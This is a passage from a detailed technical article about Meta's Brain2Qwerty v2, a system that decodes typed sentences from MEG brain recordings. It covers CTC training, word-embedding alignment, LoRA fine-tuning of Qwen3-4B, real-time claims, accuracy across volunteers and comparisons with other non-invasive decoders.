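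A tiny example shows the effect. Suppose the word is "on," there are three frames, and the encoder gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments collapse to "on":

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| o o n | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| o n n | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
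| – o n | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| o – n | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| o n – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |

The total is 0.519, so the encoder gives "on" a probability of about 52%, although no single alignment has more than 17%. The loss is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66.

Training can raise the total by favoring the alignments that best fit the signal. If the brain produces a fairly consistent pattern whenever someone types an O, alignments that place the O near that pattern will fit across thousands of sentences, while others will fit only by chance. The network therefore learns to find the keystrokes without being given their times. It doesn't have to output a letter at the exact moment of the key press, because CTC rewards only the right characters in the right order.

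If the encoder produced 100 frames for the whole sentence about cars, there would be about 4 × 10³⁸ alignments. The software doesn't have to list them, because it can add together alignments that have reached the same point in the text by the same frame and continue them as one. The text has 67 positions, made up of 33 characters and a possible blank before, between and after them, so the calculation needs a table of only 67 × 100 entries.

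Most frames contain no new character, so a network trained with CTC can learn to guess "blank" too often and skip letters. In *Myovox*, the blank's probability peaked at about 0.92. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the blank's score cut the word error rate from 77.6% to 60.6% on 200 validation sentences, without changing the network.

CTC also multiplies the frames' probabilities as if the symbol at one frame had no bearing on the symbol at another. The conformer can still pick up some spelling habits, because each frame draws on the rest of the recording, but nothing requires the result to consist of real words. For the example sentence, the encoder might produce something like this:

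cats ate npt aloqed onthos rpad

This output is invented, but its quality is realistic. It is eight single-character changes away from the correct sentence, which is a character error rate of 24%. The encoder's average is 28%, according to The Decoder. Most of the wrong letters are next to the right ones on the keyboard. One L and one space are missing, a type of error that was impossible in version 1.

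### From characters to words

The aligner first splits the characters into words wherever the encoder predicted a space. In the invented output, this gives six groups for a seven-word sentence, because "on" and "this" have run together.

The aligner uses the encoder's embeddings, the lists of numbers from which the encoder chose each letter, rather than the letters themselves. These embeddings can contain more information than the final choice. When the encoder wrote "cats," it may have rated R almost as likely as T for the third letter, and the embedding may preserve that information even though the text doesn't.

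*Text Without Typing* describes the next step as an ordinary neural network that transforms each character's embedding, followed by an average over the characters in each word:

z = (f(h₁) + f(h₂) + … + f(hₙ)) / n

where h₁ to hₙ are the embeddings of the word's n characters, f is the network, and z is the resulting word embedding. An average ignores order, which might seem to make "on" and "no" identical. But the conformer has already mixed information from neighboring frames into every embedding, so the O in "on" has a different one from the O in "no."

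The aligner is meant to make z resemble the embedding that Qwen3, the language model in the final stage, uses for the same word. Language models represent words as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where words with similar uses tend to lie close together. If the brain-derived embedding for "road" is close to Qwen3's embedding for "road," Qwen3 can process it almost as it would the written word.

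The team trained the aligner with a contrastive method, which pulls each embedding toward the right word and pushes it away from others. The usual form of such a loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(z, e₊) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, eⱼ) / τ) ]

where e₊ is the language model's embedding of the correct word, the sum runs over the correct word and a set of wrong ones, s measures the similarity of two embeddings, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The account in *Text Without Typing* fits this formula, although several variants would fit it too.

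Suppose the correct word is "road," the wrong ones are "street" and "not," and τ is 0.1, the value *Myovox* uses in a loss of this kind. Early in training, the similarities might be 0.4 for "road," 0.5 for "street" and 0.1 for "not." The fraction in the formula is then 0.27 and the loss is 1.33. If training raises the similarity to "road" to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the fraction becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

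The wrong words discourage the aligner from placing every word near the middle of the vocabulary. If training only rewarded closeness to the right word, the aligner could do fairly well this way, because the middle is moderately close to everything, but the result would be useless for telling words apart. *Myovox* describes the same danger in its own training, where only matching a set of target features can produce a "blurred average."

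According to *Text Without Typing*, training pulls an embedding toward the correct word only if the encoder spelled that word correctly. This avoids having to choose a target for a group such as "onthos", which has no single right one. However, the aligner then learns from the words that were easiest to decode, although it will mostly be needed for the harder ones. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because encoders make far fewer errors on sentences they have trained on, so most training words probably qualify.

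Both ideas come from Meta's earlier research on language that people heard or read. Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained their network contrastively. The decoder in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* predicted word embeddings. It could identify some words absent from its training data, because a predicted embedding can land near the embedding of a word it wasn't trained on. Unlike that decoder, version 2 has to find the word boundaries itself, and a missed or extra space spoils the embeddings on both sides.

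The space bar should be one of the easier keys to detect. Space is the most common character in English text, so the encoder gets many examples of it. People also usually press it with a thumb, which they use for no other key in a sentence like this. The aligner can't do much to improve the encoder's spaces, because each one is a yes-or-no decision. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, which can't easily pass back through such a decision.

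### From words to a sentence

The last stage is Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It was developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download it. Meta's team needed a downloadable model because the aligner uses the model's internal word embeddings, which companies that offer their models only as an online service don't usually reveal. Qwen3-4B is small for a current language model but large compared with version 1, whose entire network had roughly 400 million parameters, according to i-SCOOP.

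Version 1's 9-gram model judged each character by the eight before it, about a word and a half. Qwen3 can use the whole sentence. It receives both the encoder's characters and the aligner's word embeddings, and *Myovox* describes it as writing the sentence one piece at a time. At each step, it estimates

p(next word | words written so far, characters, word embeddings)

(Strictly, language models produce tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.) After "cars are not allowed on this," both "road" and "street" would make sense. The characters "rpad" make "road" much more likely, and the embedding should too if the aligner has worked.

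The characters and the embeddings partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Characters preserve letter order and help with names and rare words, and embeddings can retain some of the encoder's uncertainty. *Myovox* reports that the team tested the language model with characters alone, which gave only about six percentage points of the total improvement over the encoder.

Qwen3 writes a new sentence instead of correcting the old one letter by letter, so it can restore the missing space in "onthos" and the missing L in "aloqed" without special rules. But because it doesn't have to stay close to the characters, it can also write a fluent sentence that has little to do with what the person typed. InfoQ calls the system's ability to correct typing errors an "unexpected" result of this design, but version 1 could already correct them with a much simpler language model.

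A standard copy of Qwen3 would do this job badly. It has learned from ordinary text, not from strings such as "rpad," and it has never received embeddings derived from a brain recording. The team therefore fine-tuned it, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small correction to some of its weights, the tables of numbers that determine how it transforms its input:

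W′ = W + BA

W is one of the original tables, or matrices. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers to learn. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 81,920, or 1.25% as many. The full set of these small matrices is called an adapter.

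LoRA saves memory. *Myovox* used a version that also compresses the original weights to fine-tune a language model with seven billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. LoRA also suits small datasets. If Meta's team divided the data as in version 1, each volunteer contributed only about 2,000 training sentences, which a model with four billion adjustable parameters could largely memorize.

*Text Without Typing* reports that the team trained a separate adapter for each of the nine volunteers, then averaged the adapters to produce one language model for everyone. Much of what an adapter has to learn should be the same for every person: how to use the embeddings, which wrong letters to expect from a QWERTY keyboard, and what sort of sentences the study contains. Other differences between the adapters will be random, caused by the small training set. If those random differences are independent,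 averaging nine adapters reduces them to a third of their usual size, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number averaged. Averaging also removes real differences between people, so the method makes sense only if those matter less at this stage than the random ones.

Averaging the products BA of several LoRA adapters can give a different result from averaging the B's and the A's separately and then multiplying. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = A = 1 for one person and B = A = −1 for another. Both products are 1, so their average is 1. But the B's and the A's each average to 0, so multiplying those averages gives 0 and erases a correction that the two adapters share. In practice the difference is usually less extreme, especially if all the adapters start from the same values.

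The language model also needs to be trained on text with realistic errors. The encoder makes unusually few errors on the sentences it was trained on, so a language model that learns only from that output may rely too much on the characters. *Myovox* avoided this by splitting the training data in half and decoding each half with a network trained on the other. Meta's team used modality dropout, a technique found by its AI agents, which randomly hides either the characters or the embeddings during training so that the language model learns to use both.

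Meta calls version 2 "end-to-end," which usually means that one network learns every step from the raw input to the final output. Version 2 is less unified, since its three parts have different training goals. The term better describes how version 2 differs from systems that need a separate, hand-built procedure to find each keystroke before decoding. Version 1 also produced whole sentences, although Road to VR takes "end-to-end" to mean that only version 2 can decode more than single letters.

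### Does it work in real time?

Meta's announcement describes version 2 as "capable of real-time sentence decoding," and Road to VR lists real-time decoding among the improvements. But The Decoder reports that real-time capability is still missing, and The Next Web says the system "cannot work in real time." Much of the disagreement arises because people use "real-time" to describe a fast recording method, decoding without keystroke times, or text that appears while someone is typing.

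In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues apply the term "real-time" to the recordings, describing a model that decodes sentences "solely from real-time magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings." MEG is fast enough for a live system, but version 1 also used MEG and was not live.

#### Decoding without keystroke times

Version 2's main advance is asynchronous decoding, which uses a continuous recording without needing to know when each key was pressed. According to the abstract, deep learning replaces "hand-crafted pipelines for event detection," and CTC training is designed for data without such timings. This removes one obstacle to real-time use, but Lévy and colleagues had listed version 1's lack of real-time operation as a separate limit.

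Only version 1 needs keystroke times. The Next Web and i-SCOOP both wrote that version 2 still needs them, though i-SCOOP also says, correctly, that version 2 removes the requirement.

Other research shows how hard decoding becomes without this information. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes an Oxford comparison on 172 sentences that one person heard during MEG. Two of the systems received the start and end of each sentence but not the timing of the words. They scored 0.830 and 0.828 on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. When the researchers replaced the brain recordings with noise, the systems still scored 0.819 and 0.825, so they were getting very little from the brain recordings.

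Version 2 also receives the start and end of each sentence, but its results can't be explained in the same way. A language model that knew only the rough length of each sentence could not get 61% of the words right across a large and varied set of sentences. The difference most likely arises because finger movements produce clearer signals than listening does.

In everyday use, nobody would mark the start and end of each sentence. The system would have to detect when a person starts and stops trying to write, or the person would need some way to signal this. Otherwise, the system might turn recordings of someone resting or listening into sentences.

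#### How soon could the text appear?

Meta's announcement gives no figure for how long the text takes to appear and describes no live test. The Next Web says that no text appears until the person has finished typing. This may be another detail taken from version 1, but it fits the design of version 2.

A standard conformer uses the whole recording, so its output for the first letter can depend on the signal from the last letter. The language model then takes in all the characters and word embeddings before it writes its first word. Unless the team built a version that works with partial sentences, "cars" could not appear until the volunteer had finished typing "road," about five seconds later.

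The computation need not add much delay. On a modern graphics processor, a language model of this size can write a seven-word sentence in about a second or less, and the encoder and aligner are probably faster. If the recording can be cleaned up as it arrives, the finished sentence could appear a second or two after the last key press. Meta's phrase "real-time sentence decoding" is defensible if it means that the system returns a sentence soon after the person finishes typing it. That could be useful for conversation, since people often send messages a whole sentence at a time. It would still be much slower than ordinary typing, where each letter appears immediately.

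In the implant study *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a man known as T18 copied sentences from a screen by attempting the finger movements of touch typing. Every 120 milliseconds, the decoder updated its character probabilities using the previous 300 milliseconds of brain activity. The researchers trained it with CTC, so CTC doesn't prevent live decoding. Their decoder could produce output live because, unlike version 2, it didn't need the rest of the sentence.

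Meta could build an encoder that works the same way, but it would probably make more errors. *Myovox* gives a rough idea of how many more. Its word error rate fell from 40.6% to 26.1% when its developer replaced an encoder that used only past signals with a conformer that used the whole sentence. The two encoders also differed in design, so not all of the improvement came from looking ahead, but the developer expects a streaming version to lose most of it. The loss could be larger with MEG, because the signal for each key is weaker and the encoder may depend more on the surrounding context.

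A compromise would be to let the encoder look ahead by a fraction of a second. In the version 1 recordings, the signal that distinguished left-hand from right-hand keys peaked 40 milliseconds after the key press, so a short delay might recover much of the useful information. The language model could write a provisional sentence after each predicted space and revise it as more words arrived, as live captions do. The user would see text sooner, but earlier words could change.

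#### The effect of feedback

A live system also gives users feedback, so they can learn which attempts work, slow down when the decoder makes mistakes, and correct or repeat a word. T18 was not used to touch typing, and his performance improved noticeably over successive sessions. The volunteers in Meta's study typed without seeing any text, so they could not adapt in these ways, and a system that gave them feedback might have an error rate below 39%.

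Feedback could also make decoding harder. Version 1's designers hid the typed letters to avoid eye-movement signals. A live display would bring those signals back, along with the brain's responses to reading the text and noticing mistakes. Version 2's encoder learned from recordings of people who saw no text, so it would probably need retraining with the display on.

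## How accurate is it, and how much do people differ?

Brain2Qwerty v2 gets an average of 39% of words wrong across the nine volunteers, and 22% wrong for the volunteer it decodes best. In a seven-word sentence, that is about two or three wrong words for the average volunteer and one or two for the best. For comparison, *The 2026 PNPL Competition* cites error rates of about 5 to 10% for people transcribing recorded speech in standard tests.

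### The range between people

The abstract by Zhang and colleagues and Meta's announcement give the best volunteer's error rate, 22%, but not the worst volunteer's. The average across all nine volunteers was 39%, so the other eight averaged 41%, and the worst error rate must be at least that high.

The worst volunteer's word error rate is probably much higher than the average. In a group of nine, the best and worst results typically lie about one and a half standard deviations from the average, if results follow a bell curve. The best volunteer is 17 points below the average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points and a worst result of around 56%. In version 1, the worst MEG volunteer had a character error rate of 47%, about 1.6 times the average, and the same ratio would give a word error rate of 63% here. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the system gets more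 than half the words wrong for at least one volunteer.

The choice of test sentences would probably move one person's error rate by only about two points, which is too little to explain differences this large. The small number of people adds more uncertainty to the average error rate of 39%. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 30% to 48%, so another group of similar volunteers could easily do noticeably better or worse.

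A figure in *Text Without Typing* shows a median word error rate of 47.8% when the model trains on all nine volunteers, almost nine points above the reported average. Both numbers could describe the same system only if the volunteers' results were sharply divided. At least five people would have error rates of 47.8% or more, so the other four would have to average 28% or less. More likely, the median comes from a simpler version of the system, such as the encoder without the final language model, which has an average error rate of 55%. The median would then be below the average, which is less surprising because a few people with very poor results can pull an average up.

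### Why might people differ?

The Decoder lists the differences between participants as one of the study's open questions. Recording time is unlikely to be the main cause, since everyone spent ten hours in the scanner, although faster typists may have typed more sentences in that time. The other explanations below are conjecture.

Differences in signal strength may explain some of the variation between people. Magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, and the scanner's helmet is rigid, so a person with a smaller head has more space between the brain and some of the sensors. MEG also detects currents that run parallel to the surface of the head much better than those that point straight outward. The folds of the cortex differ from person to person, so the same finger movement could produce a clear signal in one volunteer and a faint one in another. Head movement would blur the signal further,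 especially over many sessions.

Typing habits could also affect accuracy. Decoding is easier when a person always uses the same finger for the same key, because the encoder gets consistent examples, and harder when they change fingers, hesitate over spelling or often hit the wrong key.

Basic typing skill can't fully explain the differences between people. The version 1 study included only people who could type accurately without looking, yet their character error rates with MEG still ranged from 18% to 47%. Using the public recordings from that study, researchers could measure how well a simple classifier tells left-hand from right-hand keys for each person, then compare this with the person's final error rate. The classifier's accuracy depends mostly on signal quality, so a close match would suggest that the differences come from the signal rather than from typing habits.

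Studies of implants offer little guidance on how much accuracy differs between people. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* notes that the leading speech implants were each trained and tested on a single person.

### How many sentences come out right?

For the best volunteer, the system decoded 28% of sentences perfectly and 47% with at most one wrong word, according to The Decoder. The paper's abstract rounds the second figure to "half of the sentences," while Meta's announcement says "more than half." The 47% figure is secondhand, but it is the most precise of the three and fits the abstract, so Meta's wording appears slightly exaggerated.

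These figures also reveal something about how the errors are distributed. Suppose that every sentence had seven words and that each word had an independent 22% chance of being wrong. The chance of a perfect sentence would be 0.78⁷, or about 18%. The table compares this simple model with the reported results:

| Wrong words in the sentence | Independent errors | Best volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 28% |
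| One | 35% | 19% |
| Two or more | 48% | 53% |

The system produces more perfect sentences, and far fewer with a single error, than would be expected if word errors were independent. Accounting for sentence lengths of five to nine words makes little difference. Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same sentences. One likely reason is that the language model uses each word to help interpret the others. It can correct one doubtful word when most of the others are clear, but several wrong words can cause it to misinterpret the rest.

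Because the errors cluster, more sentences need no correction, but the rest are hard to use. Assuming seven-word sentences, the 53% with two or more errors average about two and a half wrong words each.

The published sentence results cover only the best volunteer. For someone with the average error rate of 39%, the simple model predicts that 3% of seven-word sentences would be perfect and 17% would have at most one wrong word. The actual share of perfect sentences is probably somewhat higher because errors cluster, but most sentences would still contain several errors.

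Word error rate also doesn't measure how much the errors change a sentence's meaning. Suppose someone types "cars are not allowed on this road." Decoding it as "cars are not allowed on that road" or "cars are now allowed on this road" gets one word of seven wrong, an error rate of 14%, but the first is nearly right and the second means the opposite.

In a real result from the worst-performing volunteer, the system decoded the same target sentence as "had she not fallen down the stairs." Only "not" is correct, so the word error rate is 86%. The output is grammatical and gives a reader no hint of the errors. A user would need some way to approve or reject each sentence before anyone else acted on it.

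### Which letters and words are hardest?

Rare letters are probably among the hardest for version 2, as they were for version 1, which decoded Z, K and W no better than chance. Version 2 should decode K and W better, because they are more common in English than in Spanish and the new dataset is much larger. Z is still a problem, because if the 22,000 sentences were all about as long as the one about cars, they would contain only a few hundred Zs, compared with more than 70,000 Es. The language model can restore the Z in "zero" from the other letters and the context, but these help much less with an unfamiliar surname.

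Frequent words are not always easy to decode, at least when people hear them. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a system that ranks fifty candidate words using MEG recorded from the moment a word begins. "For" occurred 5,443 times in its training data, but a version that scored words by the similarity of their embeddings never ranked it in the top ten in 82 tests. Random guessing would do so 20% of the time. A version with a different training checkpoint and scoring method succeeded in 70% of tests. For "time," which had fewer than a quarter as many training examples, both versions succeeded in 73% of tests.

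One possible reason is that embeddings mainly represent meaning, and "for" has little meaning of its own. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* similarly found that brain recordings helped its decoder with verbs, while the language model contributed strongly to short grammatical words. Typing should reduce this difference, because a person types "for" with three finger movements, just like a three-letter noun. Version 2's aligner also uses similarity between word embeddings, but the encoder's characters give the language model a second source of information.

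### Where does Meta's 8% come from?

Meta doesn't name a source for the 8% word accuracy of "other non-invasive methods," but it is probably referring to *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2022 preprint of an fMRI study by Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. In his notes on the study, Andy Matuschak gives its word error rate as 92 to 94%.

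Tang's team used functional MRI to record people listening to stories, collecting about 16 hours of training data from each person. The team used each person's recordings to build a model that predicted how that person's brain would respond to any given text. To decode a new recording, the team used a language model to propose many possible word sequences, and software kept those whose predicted brain responses best matched the real one.

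The aim was to recover the meaning rather than the exact words. In a well-known example, a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet," and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet." A reader would understand much of the message, although "I" has become "she." But only the word "yet" matches, and the six substitutions and three insertions, divided by the seven words in the original sentence, give a word error rate of 129%. Matuschak therefore calls this measure misleading for such a decoder.

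The slowness of fMRI also made exact words very hard to recover. The response to each word lasts about ten seconds, so when someone hears two words a second, about twenty words can affect a single image. Version 2's volunteers spelled out every word with a series of separate finger movements, so their brain activity carried information about spelling that a listener's does not.

Even so, 8% was not unusually low for unrestricted speech. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) that methods without surgery had yet to beat chance on the standard measures for turning heard speech into text. They presented the first result clearly above chance. Their score on BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared by the output and the correct text, was 1.4 to 2.6 times that of earlier work. Meta is therefore right that earlier non-invasive brain decoders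 were very poor at recovering exact sentences. However, accuracy rose from 8% to 61% partly because the task and recording method changed, as well as because the decoder improved.

The difference is much smaller in a comparison on Meta's own typing data. When an n-gram model like version 1's corrects the output of version 2's encoder, the word error rate is 43%, or 57% word accuracy. This comparison covers only the later stages, not any improvement in the encoder.

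Meta's phrase "other non-invasive methods" must also mean only brain recordings, because sensors on the face can decode speech from muscle activity much more accurately. *Myovox* cites a system, MONA LISA, that got 12.2% of words wrong when a person silently mouthed sentences with no fixed vocabulary. Its data came from one speaker who could move their face normally. Because the method relies on muscle activity, it offers little to someone whose facial muscles are paralyzed.

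### Other non-invasive results from 2026

Most recent work without surgery still concerns speech that people hear. The tasks differ so much that a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean a better decoder:

| System | Task | Possible words | Timing information supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Qwerty v2 | Typing sentences (MEG) | Unrestricted | Start and end of each sentence | 39% of words wrong |
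| SimpleB2T | Hearing words, with five recordings of each (MEG) | 92 | Start of every word | 36.6% of words wrong |
| Reference decoder in *The 2026 PNPL Competition* | Hearing speech (MEG) | 50 | Start of every word | 74% of first choices wrong |
| Tang and colleagues, 2022 | Hearing stories (functional MRI) | Thousands | None for individual words | 92–94% of words wrong |

Even the choice of words in a short vocabulary can change the score. The competition's reference decoder was tested on the same listener with two lists of fifty words. Its first choice was right 25.6% of the time with the organizers' list and 38.8% with a list from an earlier implant study. To compare vocabularies more fairly, the organizers also estimate how much information a decoder conveys:

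information per word = C × I

C is the share of everyday language that the vocabulary covers, and I is the information, in bits, that the decoder's answer gives about a word on the list. The organizers' list scored 0.220 bits and the implant list 0.157, so the implant list was less useful for everyday communication even though its accuracy was higher.

The 25.6% may also overstate how much the decoder learned from the brain, because the decoder uses the design by d'Ascoli and colleagues, whose overlapping windows can reveal how long each word lasted. Results were much weaker for 32 other people, who each provided 40 minutes of training data or less. A different model, pretrained on about 300 hours of MEG from 800 people, ranked the right word first 6.2% of the time, against 2% for random guessing.

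Many decoders of heard speech also need to combine several recordings of the same word, because each recording is noisy. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) calls this essential for usable performance. Version 2 decodes a sentence that the person types only once. This is an advantage for communication, because repeating every word several times would make writing much slower.

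## How much of each sentence does the language model supply?

Version 2 gets about 61 of every 100 words right. Its encoder, which turns the brain signal into characters, gets about 45 right without a language model. The fine-tuned language model therefore adds a net gain of about 16 correct words per 100, although it may also introduce errors into some words that the encoder spelled correctly. Even the 45 don't come purely from the brain signal, because an encoder trained on typed English can pick up common spellings.

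The Decoder gives error rates for the encoder alone and with two kinds of language model. The last column below is a rough calculation for a sentence of seven words and 33 characters, such as "cars are not allowed on this road."

| System | Word error rate | Character error rate | Wrong characters per wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% | 2.4 |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43% | 26% | 2.9 |
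| Full version 2 | 39% | 31% | 3.7 |

The 43% word error rate in the middle row comes from version 2's new encoder followed by the kind of language model that version 1 used, although *Text Without Typing* presents it as version 1's result. Version 1 worked on Spanish sentences with known keystroke times, and its published results are character error rates.

Meta's announcement credits fine-tuned language models with "bridging the gap between noisy brain recordings and coherent language." The table suggests a smaller role for the fine-tuning. A simple n-gram model provides 12 of the 16 points of improvement, and replacing it with a four-billion-parameter language model provides the other four. The larger model still removes about one in eleven of the word errors that the n-gram model leaves, but it also gets more characters wrong.

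### Why do the characters get worse?

An n-gram model makes local repairs, such as changing "rpad" to "road." It is unlikely to replace a whole sentence, so its output stays close to the encoder's letters. Qwen3, the language model in version 2, writes a new sentence. It is trained to produce the correct sentence, and every correct sentence it has learned from is fluent English, so it tends to write fluent English even when the brain signal is too weak to show what the person typed.

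The language model can lower the average word error rate while raising the average character error rate. Suppose the encoder gets 28% of the characters and 55% of the words wrong in each of two equally long sentences. The language model corrects the first sentence completely but turns the second into an unrelated sentence, with 62% of the characters and 78% of the words wrong. The average character error rate rises to 31%, while the average word error rate falls to 39%.

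These numbers are invented to match the reported averages, but the last column of the table suggests the same pattern. The encoder's wrong words are mostly misspellings, with two or three incorrect characters each. The full system's wrong words have nearly four, which usually means a different word at this length.

In an extreme case, from the worst-performing volunteer, the system decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs." Turning one sentence into the other takes 18 single-character changes, a character error rate of 55%. The rate isn't higher because any two English sentences of similar length share some letters by chance.

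The invented encoder output used earlier, "cats ate npt aloqed onthos rpad," makes a useful comparison:

| Output | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| cats ate npt aloqed onthos rpad | 100% | 24% |
| had she not fallen down the stairs | 86% | 55% |

The sentence about the stairs has the lower word error rate, but nobody could recover the original from it, while many readers could work out the first line. The first line also looks wrong, so readers know to be careful with it.

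### Measuring meaning

Meta's team also used a semantic error rate, which The Decoder describes as a measure of how far the meaning drifts from the target sentence. The full system did best on it, but the article gives no values or formula. Measures of this kind usually turn each sentence into an embedding that represents its meaning and calculate something like

semantic error = 1 − cos(e(output), e(target))

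where e is the embedding and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Identical sentences score 0.

Paraphrases score well on such a measure. "Automobiles are banned from this street" has a word error rate of 71% against the sentence about cars, although it means nearly the same thing. But embeddings can also place "cars are now allowed on this road" close to the original, although it means the opposite, because the two sentences share a subject and almost all their words. Semantic scores also need a baseline, because in the Oxford comparison of decoders for heard speech, systems scored above 0.8 on a similarity measure even when their input was noise.

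### What do the word embeddings add?

Qwen3 receives both the encoder's characters and the aligner's word embeddings. According to *Myovox*, Meta's team tested it with the characters alone, and the word error rate was roughly 49%, about six points lower than the encoder's. Adding the embeddings therefore accounts for about ten points of the 16-point improvement over the encoder.

With characters alone, the large language model did worse than the n-gram model, which reached 43%, probably because the two received different information. Version 1's n-gram model used the probability of every possible character, so it could choose the encoder's second or third guess if that made a better word. If version 2's n-gram model worked the same way, it had an advantage over a language model that received only the encoder's final choices.

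The word embeddings retain some of the encoder's uncertainty about its letters. Much of their benefit may therefore come from passing on more of the brain signal rather than from Qwen3's knowledge of English. This could be tested by giving Qwen3 the encoder's several best guesses for each word as text. If that closed most of the ten-point gap, it would suggest that the embeddings help mainly by conveying uncertainty.

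### Is the encoder the limit?

According to *Myovox*, Meta's team concludes that the final result depends largely on the quality of the encoder. The comparison with version 1 supports this. Without a language model, version 1 got 38% of characters wrong, even though it was given the timing of each keystroke. Version 2's encoder gets 28% wrong without that timing. The languages and amounts of data differ, but this 10-point improvement is much larger than the four-point difference in word error between the two language models.

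*Myovox* found a similar pattern with signals from face muscles. A better encoder cut the word error rate by 14.5 points, and all later additions, including a second encoder and a fine-tuned language model, cut it by another 7.6. In implant research, Zhang, He and colleagues set a record with a better encoder and an ordinary n-gram model (*A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, 2025). When they connected the encoder directly to a large language model, the word error rate was 10.22%.

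Evidence also suggests that language models could do more with the encoders they have. In the final stage of *Myovox*, a language model receives a list of candidate sentences and either chooses one or writes a corrected version. The system gets 18.5% of words wrong. Someone who knew the answer and always picked the best candidate would get 9.3% wrong, so about half of the errors were avoidable in principle. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* similarly reports that its software often had a better candidate than the one it selected. But choosing correctly without knowing the answer may require a clearer signal from the encoder.

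### How much should a decoder trust its language model?

SimpleB2T, the Oxford decoder of heard words, makes this choice explicit. It scores each possible sentence by adding two terms:

score = evidence from the brain + λ × log p(sentence)

The second term is the language model's probability for the sentence, and λ sets how much it counts. With five recordings of each word, the word error rate changed as follows:

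| λ | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (no language model) | 74.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% |

The language model alone got 73.8% wrong. Each source was therefore poor by itself, but the combination was far better. When the language model was given too much weight, however, the system began to replace the sentences the person had heard with likely ones.

The best balance depends on the signal. The Oxford researchers found that the best λ fell as they combined more recordings of each word. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) compared heard speech with imagined speech, which produces weaker brain responses. The language model helped more with imagined speech, and the best setting gave the model more weight there.

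Version 2 has no such λ in its final stage, as far as published descriptions show. Qwen3 learns during fine-tuning how closely to follow its input, and it uses one averaged set of corrections for all nine volunteers. It should therefore contribute most for the volunteers with the weakest signals, who also provide the least evidence for it to work from. The sentence about the stairs came from one of these volunteers.

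### Controls that separate brain from language

A decoder with a strong language model can produce good English without using the brain recordings, so researchers need controls. The tests of SimpleB2T used three. The researchers first ran the language model alone to measure how accurate guesses based on ordinary English can be. Next, they replaced the brain recordings with noise that had similar statistical properties. Finally, they used real recordings but shuffled the predictions among the test words, so that each word was paired with a prediction made from the brain's response to a different word.

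| Input to SimpleB2T | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 73.8% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |
| Shuffled brain predictions and language model | 88.3% |
| Correct brain predictions and language model | 36.6% |

Noise and shuffled predictions gave worse results than no brain input, because the false evidence steered the language model away from likely sentences. The shuffled test is stricter. A decoder might do badly on noise simply because noise is unlike its training data, whereas shuffled predictions look normal and are only matched to the wrong words.

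The Decoder, *Text Without Typing* and *Myovox* describe comparing version 2 with the encoder alone and testing it with characters alone, but none mentions a test with noise or shuffled recordings. The synthetic-signal test described earlier used version 1, so it doesn't show how version 2 handles such input.

The encoder gets 72% of characters right without a separate language model, which is strong evidence that version 2 uses brain signals. Always guessing the most common character was right only 14% of the time in version 1's Spanish sentences. Spelling patterns can't explain so large a difference if the test sentences are new to the encoder. The wide variation in accuracy between volunteers also fits with the system using brain signals, since a system that mostly guessed from English would do about equally well for everyone.

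The encoder's result can't show how the complete system behaves when there is nothing to decode. Researchers could give the system noise, or a recording of someone sitting still, and count how often it produces a convincing sentence. They could also pair one person's recording with another sentence's start and end times. These tests would directly measure the risk that the system invents sentences, and Meta's team already has the recordings needed for most of them.

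The check for memorized sentences in *Myovox* doesn't measure this risk. It counts only correct output, so it would miss a fluent sentence that is entirely wrong.

### Is a fluent sentence better for the user?

Meta's team considers the word and semantic scores more relevant than the character score, because communication depends on meaning. This is reasonable for most messages, since a reader cares whether "cars" and "road" are right and can ignore a misspelling. Text full of wrong letters is also tiring to read.

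*The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) goes further by making meaning the target of the decoder. Its system converts the MEG recording of a whole heard sentence into an embedding of the sentence's meaning, then generates text from that. They argue that the brain represents meaning across more regions and over longer periods than individual sounds or words, which should make it easier to detect from outside the head. In typing, by contrast, each letter has its own finger movement, so a decoder has direct evidence about the spelling. It discards some of that evidence whenever it selects a more fluent sentence instead. This can change the meaning of names, numbers, addresses and doses of medicine, which depends on the exact characters.

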